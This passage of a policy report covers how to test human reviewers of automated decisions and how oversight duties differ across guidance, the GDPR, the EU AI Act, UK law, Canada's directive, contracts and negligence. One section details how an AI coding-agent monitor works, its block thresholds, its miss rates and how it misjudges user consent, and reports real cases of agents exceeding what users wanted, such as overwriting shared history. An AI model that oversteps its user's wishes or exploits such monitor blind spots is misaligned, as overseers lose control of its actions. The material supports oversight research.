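A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a recruiter catches. A recruiter who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has an observed catch rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. If one file in 100 is a plant, collecting 100 results for one recruiter takes 10,000 reviews, or the rejections from more than ten vacancies. The firm may therefore be able to judge its recruiters as a group long before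 it can judge each one.

The main weakness of planted errors is that they cover only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. If the agent's real mistakes are subtler, the test will overstate the catch rate, and the formula will understate how often the agent is wrong. Basing planted errors on past mistakes, such as rejections the firm reversed after a complaint, reduces this problem.

Blind review instead uses cases from ordinary work. Suppose the recruiter approves 940 of the tool's 950 rejections. A second recruiter reads a random 200 of the 940, mixed with other applications, without seeing the tool's score or the first recruiter's decision. If the second recruiter would have put forward one or two of them, the low override rate looks justified. If they would have put forward 20, the first recruiter may have missed about 94 good applicants among the 940. Recruiters also disagree over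 matters of taste, so a third person should decide the disputed files before the firm draws a conclusion.

Where reviewers rely on an automated checker, Gan and Gan recommend testing the reviewers alone, the checker alone, and the two together. If the person and the checker have independent evidence and the person uses both fully, the square of their combined d′ score should equal the sum of the squares of their separate scores. For example, a person who scores 1.65 alone and a checker that scores 2.5 should reach about 3 together. A clearly lower result suggests that the person defers to the checker or that both rely on the same evidence.

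Testing without the checker also shows what would happen if it failed. In a mathematical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. The organisation therefore stops paying for routine practice, and its staff detect only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. These figures come from a model, but a firm that tested its staff only with the checker on would miss such a weakness.

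Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted test case could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. If reviewers keep missing planted cases after that, the firm should redesign the role or stop counting it as a safeguard.

### Monitors that call on people

Automated monitors can watch far more activity than people can. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as attempts at unauthorised access, repeated failures to use a tool, or unusual sequences of actions. A low-risk alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a high-risk one should pause the agent until someone has looked at it.

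Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such monitor. A fast filter first allows or blocks each action that might do damage, and errs towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter blocked. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the monitor stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if it can't ask.

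In Anthropic's tests of that version, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by its employees' agents. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not want it to overwrite the shared history.

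Later tests gave different figures. The monitor missed 11% of the planted commands in the August study. After Anthropic strengthened it with help from the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in a test built from 128 deliberately ambiguous situations. Deployers therefore need to test a monitor on their own work.

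The false-alarm rate determines whether people can review alerts effectively. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous, and a person reviews everything the monitor blocks. With both stages, the person would get about 48 alerts, eight of them real. With the fast filter alone, the person would get about 860, nine of them real. The filter alone flags one more dangerous action, but it recreates the stream of mostly harmless requests that makes reviewers stop reading.

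Even a good monitor may raise more alerts than people can examine. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after software has filtered and summarised them. Those 50 may be well chosen, but people who read only them can't discover what the filter wrongly discards. Reviewing a small random sample of the discarded flags would help to reveal these errors.

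### Training, time and authority

IMDA recommends teaching reviewers how agents commonly fail, for example by relying on an outdated policy. It also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting trainees practise on real system errors, because seeing such errors can help people spot them. Training can't replace knowledge of the work, so a firm shouldn't ask someone who can't program to approve code.

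People also need practice to keep their skills. Gan and Gan describe how American rules protect the skills of nuclear reactor operators. To keep active status, a licensed operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every operator also takes an annual test. The hiring firm could have its recruiters practice sorting by hand on a similar schedule, such as one vacancy a quarter, though it should base the amount on test results and not on hours alone.

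The ICO tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. A firm can work out what is manageable by planting errors at different workloads and finding where the catch rate drops. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for long-running work. The decline over a session in Anthropic's study makes it plausible that these measures help, but the study didn't test whether a break restores attention.

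The job should also be one people want to do well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links Sterz and colleagues' conditions to job design and argues that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely. Pay and targets matter at least as much. Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and separate the reviewer's job from anyone who benefits when the system's output is approved. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly shouldn't be the only person checking the rejections.

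Finally, the reviewer needs authority beyond the individual case. The ICO says reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and that their job descriptions should reflect this. A recruiter who notices that the tool keeps rejecting people with career breaks can reverse those rejections one at a time. To help applicants whose files go to other recruiters, the recruiter must be able to have the tool suspended while somebody finds the fault.

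## What makes guidance voluntary and a duty binding

IMDA and the ICO both advise organisations to train their reviewers and give them real authority. Ignoring IMDA's advice does not in itself break the law, but ignoring the ICO's may well do so. Because the two sets of advice read much the same, their wording is a poor guide to what is compulsory. More useful questions are who issued the rule and with what power, whom it addresses, what follows from ignoring it, and who judges compliance.

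### Four tests

| | Who issued it, and with what power | Whom it addresses | What follows from ignoring it | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government advice** | A public body, using no power to compel | Any organisation that wants it | Nothing by itself | The organisation |
| **A regulator's guidance on existing law** | A body that can enforce the law but not rewrite it | Everyone the law covers | Nothing by itself, but enforcement if the conduct also breaks the law | The regulator, then the courts |
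| **An internal policy** | Management, through its authority over staff | Staff | Discipline, or an end to the project | Management |
| **A contract term** | The parties, by agreement | The parties | A claim for damages, or an end to the contract | A court or arbitrator, if they disagree |
| **A statute** | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | Whatever fines, orders or claims it provides for | Regulators and courts |

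A public body with legal powers can still issue voluntary guidance. Singapore's PDPC enforces the country's data protection law, but it made its 2020 framework voluntary. A company that leaves people out of the loop against PDPC's advice therefore breaks no rule unless a law requires human involvement.

A regulator's guidance on existing law is harder to classify as voluntary or binding. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, published a report on human oversight in 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes that report as useful but not legally binding. In a later checklist, EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low. An organisation can comply with the law without following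 its regulator's suggestions, but it may then have to defend its choice to that regulator.

The Dutch data protection authority published guidance in July 2025 on how to involve people in automated decisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about those decisions. The conduct dated from 2018 to 2022, before the guidance existed, so the authority was enforcing a law that already applied at the time.

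Voluntary guidance also leaves existing law in force. An Australian employer that ignores the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's guidance still must not discriminate unlawfully against older applicants, whether a person or a ranking tool rejects them. Following guidance doesn't excuse a breach either. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that organisations remain responsible for complying with other laws that the guidance doesn't cover.

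### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and its Article 22 restricts some decisions that no person really makes. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out three conditions: there must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The regulation's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant effect. If the hiring firm lets its tool reject 950 applicants and no recruiter looks at them, those rejections almost certainly meet all three conditions.

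Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token review, so the article still applies to a firm whose recruiter approves every rejection without reading it. The authorities also read the article as a prohibition, so the firm can break it even if no applicant objects.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

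The hiring firm would struggle to use these exceptions. Its recruiters could review all 950 rejections in about 32 hours, which makes it hard to argue that full automation is necessary. Consent is doubtful too, because an applicant who fears losing the job by refusing isn't choosing freely. The ICO reached a similar view under British law. In its *Key findings* on recruitment, the regulator considers both consent and contract unlikely to be an appropriate legal basis for using applicants' data in most hiring.

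Article 22 can also apply to the company that produces a score. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, rated people's creditworthiness but didn't refuse them loans. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies could have argued that Article 22 didn't apply to them, the bureau because it refused nobody and the lender because an employee had signed the refusal.

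Suppose the hiring firm's vendor scores applicants on its own computers, and the recruiter rejects nearly everyone below 62. By the same reasoning, the vendor's score could count as the decision, and the vendor could have duties under Article 22 as well as the firm. This argument extends a ruling about credit to hiring, and it would be weaker if the recruiter often put forward low-scoring applicants. But the vendor can't safely assume it has no such duties just because someone at its customer's office makes the final click.

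Applicants are also entitled to an explanation of a fully automated decision. In February 2025 the same court held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must put that claim to an authority or court rather than refuse to answer. The hiring firm would therefore need more information from its vendor than an applicant's score.

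The Uber case is the largest test of Article 22 so far. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of EU data protection authorities, says that Uber automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were closed. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority that received the original complaint, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. But in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes an Uber spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said that the company's policies include human reviews. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

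### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves as well as their use. It treats AI intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Employment* gives an automated job-matching and ranking tool as an example. The Act has exceptions for some systems with minor roles, but the Commission considers that a job-matching tool doesn't qualify if its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers.

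A recruiter who genuinely decides takes the case out of Article 22 of the GDPR, but doesn't take the tool out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Ranking 1,000 applicants is not a narrow or preparatory task, and it doesn't just improve work a person has already done. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, which discusses the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that human involvement matters to the classification only as evidence that the tool's task is one of these kinds.

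Article 14 obliges the provider (the developer, in this report's terms) to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The provider must enable these people to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

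Neither article fixes one degree of human involvement. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Act comes closest to a fixed rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their bodily features, for example by matching faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

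Article 14 of the AI Act alone might let the hiring firm put a recruiter over the loop, able to monitor the tool and stop it. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, any rejection the recruiter never considered would still count as solely automated. The firm has to satisfy both laws, so the AI Act's flexible wording gives it less freedom than it seems to.

These AI Act duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published that July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states' Council chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

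Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act's requirements will cover a recruitment system already on the EU market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. A private employer that buys a ranking tool in 2026 could therefore avoid Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely if no one substantially modifies the tool, but the employer would still have to follow the GDPR.

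### Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and on 5 February 2026 Articles 22A to 22D replaced its Article 22. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision, let them make representations, give them access to human intervention and let them contest the outcome. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

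Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies even partly on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a contractual or legal ground together with a substantial public interest. These conditions could apply to a ranking tool that uses an applicant's mention of an illness to interpret a career break, even if the firm never asked about health.

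On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, expects the reviewer to understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the discretion to change the outcome before it takes effect. This applies to every decision. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in its data doesn't count either. The ICO also tells organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which can be hard for a reviewer to challenge, and to record what the reviewer did.

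For the 950 rejections, the draft seems to lead to these results:

| What the firm does | Position under the draft guidance |
|---|---|
| A recruiter weighs all 950 files and can reverse any rejection | Meaningful involvement |
| A recruiter weighs a random 95 | Meaningful involvement for those 95; the other 855 are solely automated |
| Each e-mail waits an hour, during which a recruiter may stop it | Solely automated wherever the recruiter didn't consider the application |
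| Nobody reads the files, but a rejected applicant can appeal | Solely automated; the appeal is a safeguard |

Someone who can stop an e-mail has not necessarily considered the application, so a firm that relies on the hour's delay should provide the four safeguards.

Some automatic rejections do not count as decisions in the ICO's sense. If the firm asks whether applicants have the right to work in the UK and its software removes those who answer no, the ICO regards the software as merely applying a rule set by a person. A rejection based on the ranking tool's cutoff of 62 is harder to classify. It counts as a decision because the tool evaluated the applicant to produce the score, even though a person chose the cutoff and applying it takes no judgement.

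The guidance on AI and automated decisions still appears to be a draft, since ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, listed it as forthcoming on 13 November 2026. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code on both subjects. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) describes a call for evidence on agents that will inform the code. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced that a new Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September with the same powers. These developments do not delay the duty, because Articles 22A to 22D are already law.

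### What British employers were doing

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired* on the same day as the draft. The report draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, especially when they rejected people.

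Employers that mistakenly thought no automated decision was taking place hadn't set up the safeguards for one. Much of the privacy information they gave candidates was too general to explain how the tools used their data. Many employers had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on. Only a few regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias.

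The law firm Ropes & Gray imagines a tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and gives a manager a shortlist of ten. The manager glances at it and invites all ten. A person has technically chosen whom to interview, but nobody has considered the other 490 applicants. Blake Morgan similarly explains that a manager who shortlists whoever scored highest isn't meaningfully involved.

The ICO didn't audit these employers or measure harm to applicants, and it doesn't report what share misclassified their decisions. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than the rest. The ICO cites a separate survey by the background-checking company Zinc, which suggests that fully automated rejection is common. Of 1,000 UK recruitment and human-resources professionals, 37% reported using it.

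### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* ties the human role to the likely impact of a decision. It is an internal policy for federal institutions and doesn't bind private companies. Consequences for ignoring it can include any measure available under Canada's Financial Administration Act.

Before a federal body uses an automated system, it must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the decision at one of four levels. The human-involvement rule in the 2023 text works like this:

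| Level | Likely effects | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, usually brief and reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate impact, usually short-term and reversible | As for Level I |
| III | High impact, often lasting and hard to reverse | People must be able to intervene along the way, and a person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high impact, often permanent | As for Level III |

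A Level III system also needs approval from the head of the department, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* summarises the changes as greater transparency, stronger senior accountability and better testing, and mentions no change to the human role.

Canada's levels specify a degree of human involvement for severe harm, which PDPC's matrix left blank. They are based on severity, duration and reversibility, but not on how often the system errs or whether a person would notice. The directive could therefore require a human decision at Level III even if the official made more mistakes than the software.

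According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that assist an officer as well as those that replace one. So if a federal department ranked job applicants with the tool, and their rejection counted as an administrative decision, it would have to assess the tool's impact however much its recruiters were involved. The impact level isn't obvious, because missing one vacancy may be a moderate, short-term loss but is hard to reverse once someone else has the job. If the department chose Level II, it could let the tool reject applicants, but at Level III an official would have to decide every rejection.

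### What the employer may still choose

For a private employer that recruits in each place, the position in December 2026 is roughly as follows.

| Rules | Do they bind the employer now? | What it may still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Australian and Singaporean guidance | No | Any human role that other law permits |
| EU GDPR | Yes | How to organise a genuine review of each rejection; full automation only under an exception |
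| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No; from 2 December 2027 for new or substantially modified tools | Any degree of oversight that is effective and suits the risk, subject to the GDPR |
| UK GDPR | Yes | A genuine review of each rejection, or full automation with safeguards |
| Canada's directive | No | Any human role that other Canadian law permits |

In Britain, the ICO expressly lets employers choose whether to involve a person meaningfully or to automate and provide the safeguards. If few rejected applicants appeal, automation will be much cheaper. But if ten of the 950 were good enough for the job and only one of them appeals, the firm would lose at least nine suitable people while still meeting its duty to offer human intervention.

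If the tool alone rejects an applicant, the British rules provide four safeguards, but an applicant whom a recruiter rejects after genuinely considering a biased score doesn't get them under these articles. The ICO suggests that meaningful human involvement can be its own safeguard. But in experiments on biased hiring advice, people who made the final choice themselves still followed unfair recommendations. An employer could offer every rejected applicant an appeal, even where the law doesn't require one.

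### The case for voluntary guidance

Supporters of voluntary guidance argue that an organisation knows its own work better than a legislator does, that a government can revise advice faster than law, and that companies will share what they learn if they don't fear punishment.

There are good reasons to fit the human role to the context. A law that required a person to approve every decision would stop Grab from matching passengers with drivers, and would have made little sense for the pipe-finding tool in Flint. But a binding rule needn't be so rigid. The AI Act makes oversight a duty and lets its form vary with the risk, while Britain lets employers choose between two lawful arrangements. The need for flexibility is therefore a reason to avoid setting a single degree of human involvement in law, but only a weak reason to have no law.

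Voluntary guidance is sometimes revised faster than binding rules, but not always. Singapore revised its framework for agents four months after publishing it. The EU took eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, to propose and publish its AI Act amendments, which mostly adjusted existing rules. Yet Singapore's general framework has not changed since January 2020, while Canada amended its binding directive in 2021, 2023 and 2025. How quickly a text changes depends on who has to agree to the change and whether anybody schedules a review, which Canada's directive calls for every two years.

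Companies seem willing to describe their methods when nothing is at stake. Dayos, Tencent and others let IMDA publish accounts of methods that other firms can copy, though these accounts include little about how many errors the reviewers missed. The ICO, which had enforcement powers, also learned a lot from voluntary conversations with employers. It named none of them, which may have affected their candour more than whether the underlying rules were binding.

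All three arguments assume that organisations follow the advice, but good evidence on this is scarce. The closest evidence comes from Britain, where the regulator wrote to 16 organisations about automated recruitment. According to ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), they committed to act on its recommendations. Those commitments concerned a binding law that the regulator can punish breaches of, so they don't show how employers would respond to advice alone.

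### The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules argue that everyone deserves minimum protection, that affected people need a remedy, and that careful firms shouldn't lose business to careless ones.

The law sets a minimum, but the British findings show how far practice can fall below it. A duty to avoid token human review had existed for years when the ICO found employers making solely automated decisions without realising it. This suggests that a legislature achieves little by requiring "meaningful" involvement unless someone explains the word and checks what employers do. It gives little support to voluntary guidance, since employers that misunderstand a legal duty may do no better with optional advice.

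Binding rules can give people remedies that advice can't. In May 2025, after the EU court's ruling on explanations, an Austrian court ordered a credit agency to give a person proper information within four weeks. But when more than 170 Uber drivers complained through a French human-rights group in 2020, the authority didn't fine Uber for its automated decisions until August 2026. An appeal is still to come, and the fine doesn't repay drivers' lost income.

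A remedy also depends on the regulator's willingness to act. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics had accused the British regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened it with legal action. Applicants also have to know they have grounds to complain, which is unlikely if the employer hasn't recognised its decisions as automated. Even so, a rejected applicant gets more from a right that takes six years to enforce than from advice the employer was free to ignore.

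A binding rule removes the advantage of carelessness only if a firm is likely enough to face a penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping the review saves the hiring firm 32 hours on each of 50 vacancies a year. At £20 an hour, the firm saves £32,000 a year. A £500,000 fine would outweigh that saving only if the firm had more than a 6.4% chance of paying it each year. If enforcement is rarer than that, careful competitors still bear a cost that the careless firm avoids. Damage to the firm's reputation might change the calculation, but only if people find out that it skipped the review.

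The AI Act's transitional rule spares users of existing tools a sudden expense, but it also gives them an advantage over users of similar, newer tools. If two employers used similar ranking tools in 2028, one on the market since 2026 and the other new, only the employer with the new tool would come under Articles 14 and 26. The other would have a reason to avoid substantial improvements to its tool, even ones that made it fairer, because they would bring the duties into force.

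On this evidence, voluntary guidance is most promising where the organisation that chooses the human role also bears the losses from mistakes. A retailer whose agent refunds too much money has a strong reason to follow good advice. The hiring firm has much less reason, because its mistakes mostly harm rejected applicants. For decisions like hiring, a binding minimum seems justified even though enforcement is slow and uneven. Guidance can then help employers choose how to meet that minimum.

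## How a voluntary choice becomes an obligation

An organisation can become bound to involve a person even where no statute requires it. It may promise a human check in a contract or advertise one to the public. A court may treat published guidance as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done, and a regulator may expect an explanation from a firm that did not follow it.

### Contract terms

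A contract can bind a supplier to a document that its publisher calls voluntary. The usual method is incorporation by reference, in which the contract names the document and requires the supplier to comply with it.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, written for Australian government buyers, turns Australia's voluntary AI Ethics Principles into obligations for sellers that sign. One of the principles is that human oversight of AI systems "should be enabled". The template lists the principles alongside the Privacy Act and the Crimes Act, under the words "must comply with".

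Another clause requires the seller to adopt relevant best practice and comply with all applicable industry standards, codes and guidelines. Lawyers could argue about whether this includes the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's guidance, which isn't specific to any industry. A buyer can avoid the argument by naming the guidance in the space the template provides in the contract's details.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) take a different approach and write the duties out in full. The two models compare as follows:

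| | EU clauses | Australian template |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt | A "circuit breaker" that the buyer can operate directly or tell the seller to use |
| Overriding its output | The supplier must make this possible for the people overseeing it | An optional clause has the seller give the buyer's staff the information and guidance to do so |
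| Proof of compliance | The buyer may audit once a year, or when someone substantially modifies the system | An optional clause gives the seller ten business days to show that it meets the standard ISO/IEC 42001 |
| If the supplier falls short | Immediate correction; default if it doesn't fix what an audit found within a reasonable time | A plan to cure the problem, due five days after the buyer asks |

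Neither set of model clauses binds anyone who hasn't signed it. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the EU clauses as non-binding templates, and the Commission says they aren't its official position. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* notes that the Australian agency's clauses are optional too. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* reports that the EU clauses are becoming a reference for contracts between companies, so private firms may also encounter such terms.

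The EU clause on human oversight closely follows Article 14 of the AI Act. A supplier that signs the clauses in 2026 must provide its customer with the required oversight features from delivery, although the Act's own duties start later and may never apply to its tool.

Both models mainly require the supplier to make oversight possible, and neither fixes how many decisions a person must read. The EU clauses have a blank annex for specific oversight measures, and a buyer that leaves it blank may get a working stop button with nobody assigned to press it. The annex is a good place to specify in full who acts on each decision, when, and with what power. Buyers can also ask for these details before they choose a supplier. The law firm Sparke Helmore suggests that Australian agencies ask tenderers for a human intervention plan where one is needed.

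A supplier that breaks a contract term normally owes compensation for the resulting loss. Suppose the hiring firm also recruits for a city council and warrants (formally promises) that a recruiter will review every rejection, but reviews only 95 of the 950. The 855 missing reviews would have taken 28.5 hours at two minutes each and cost £570 at £20 an hour. If the council can't prove any further loss, its damages may be little more than £570. An audit and the loss of the contract are probably greater risks to the firm. The rejected applicants usually can't enforce the promise because they aren't parties to the contract.

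An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, can cost far more. The EU clauses make the vendor cover claims against the buyer for breaches of data protection rights that result from using the system. On a literal reading, the vendor could have to pay for the council's decision to let the tool reject people without a reviewer, so it has good reason to limit the indemnity to faults it controls.

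Contracts with consumers can promise human judgement as well. In the United States, families of patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. The insurance documents described clinical staff and physicians as making the decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claim proceed. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions, and the judge didn't rule on whether it had made them.

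The version of the document that a contract incorporates also matters, because IMDA expects to keep updating its framework for AI agents. A contract that requires compliance with version 1.5 fixes the supplier's duties, while one that refers to the framework "as amended" lets IMDA change them without either party's agreement. Much of the framework consists of things to consider, so a duty to comply with it may mean only a duty to consider them. A buyer that wants a person to approve payments should therefore say so in the contract.

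### Reasonable care

Negligence law can apply even if the organisation promised nothing. The injured person must show that the organisation owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. Published guidance is mostly relevant to whether the organisation took reasonable care. It can show that people knew of a danger and had a precaution available, but the court still decides whether a reasonable organisation would have taken that precaution.

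Suppose an autonomous forklift injures a worker at a site where nobody could override it. The worker's lawyer could point out that Australian guidance has recommended human override points since October 2025. The site's owner could answer that the advice was voluntary and too general to suit this machine. A court could consider both arguments and treat neither as decisive.

Following common practice doesn't prove that a firm took reasonable care either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm that radio warnings would have helped them avoid, although few tug owners then supplied radios. An Australian firm might similarly argue that most organisations ignore the guidance. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had put the relevant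 practices in place. A court could still conclude that organisations without those practices, including the firm, were careless.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The claimant generally has to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. In Anthropic's test, people reviewing a coding agent's commands approved most of the dangerous ones. A company whose agent deleted a customer's files could use that result to argue that a human reviewer would probably have approved the command. The same result would weaken the defense of a company that relied on human approval as its only safeguard, because the company should have known how weak that safeguard was.

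Courts have only begun to apply these rules to AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A Canadian tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal didn't base its decision on any AI guidance, so it's still unclear how much weight courts will give such guidance.

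Negligence suits the forklift better than the hiring tool, because courts are more willing to recognise a duty to prevent injury than a duty to prevent purely financial loss. A rejected applicant would more naturally rely on discrimination law. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's guidance includes a table of general laws that may apply when AI causes harm. Applied to this report's examples, it gives roughly this:

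| What happened | Laws that may apply in Australia | What a court might ask about the human role |
|---|---|---|
| A forklift injures a worker | Work health and safety law, negligence | Could anyone have stopped it in time? |
| A ranking tool rejects older applicants unfairly | Discrimination law, including the Fair Work Act | Did anyone compare results by age? |
| A chatbot misinforms a customer | Consumer law on misleading conduct, and on providing services with due care and skill | Did anyone check its answers? |
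| An agent leaks customers' details | Privacy law, negligence, directors' duties | Who decided what it could reach, and did the board consider the risk? |

The guidance also notes that privacy rules on some automated decisions apply from 10 December 2026. These rules concern transparency, so an organisation may have to describe its use of such decisions even if it can still choose how much to involve a person.

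### Public claims of human review

A firm might tell applicants on its careers page that a recruiter reads every application. The firm had no duty to make this claim, but if the recruiter reads only the top 50, the claim is false. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading conduct in trade or commerce, and has a separate rule against misleading people who are looking for work. The firm can break the general rule without meaning to deceive anyone. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's table covers false statements about how well an AI system performs and failing to say when an organisation is using one.

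Vaguer claims are harder to judge. "Our hiring decisions have human oversight" might be literally true if a recruiter clicks "approve" on 950 rejections in an hour, but an applicant would reasonably understand it to mean that someone had considered their application. The test is the overall impression, so a firm can't rely on a definition of "oversight" that its readers have never seen.

The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against a related kind of claim, DoNotPay's marketing of its AI service as a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to assess its work. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. The case concerned how well the AI performed, but an unsupported claim that people check an AI's work could mislead customers in the same way.

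The simplest protection is to describe the arrangement exactly. The firm could write: "Software ranks all applications. A recruiter reads the 50 highest and a sample of the rest." Some applicants may dislike this, but they can decide whether to apply based on accurate information. Whoever changes the recruiter's role also has to update the page, which is easy to forget when the firm reduces its checks in stages.

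### Supervisors' expectations

Financial regulators can influence a firm's choices without making a binding rule. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, began consulting on guidelines for AI risk management in November 2025. The draft covers board oversight, a register of AI uses, an assessment of how much each use matters, and controls, including human oversight. MAS proposed giving firms a year to adapt once it issues the final text.

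Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but how well a firm follows the guidelines can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. A bank with a poor assessment can expect closer supervision, and unlike the hiring firm, it needs its supervisor's goodwill. So a bank that lets an agent approve loans without human oversight should be ready to explain why to an examiner, even if no rule requires a person to approve each loan.

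The expectation still leaves a bank some freedom. The bank could use test results to show an examiner that human reviewers added more errors than they removed, and that an automated block worked better. That case is easier to make than arguing that the guideline was optional.

### American states and named frameworks

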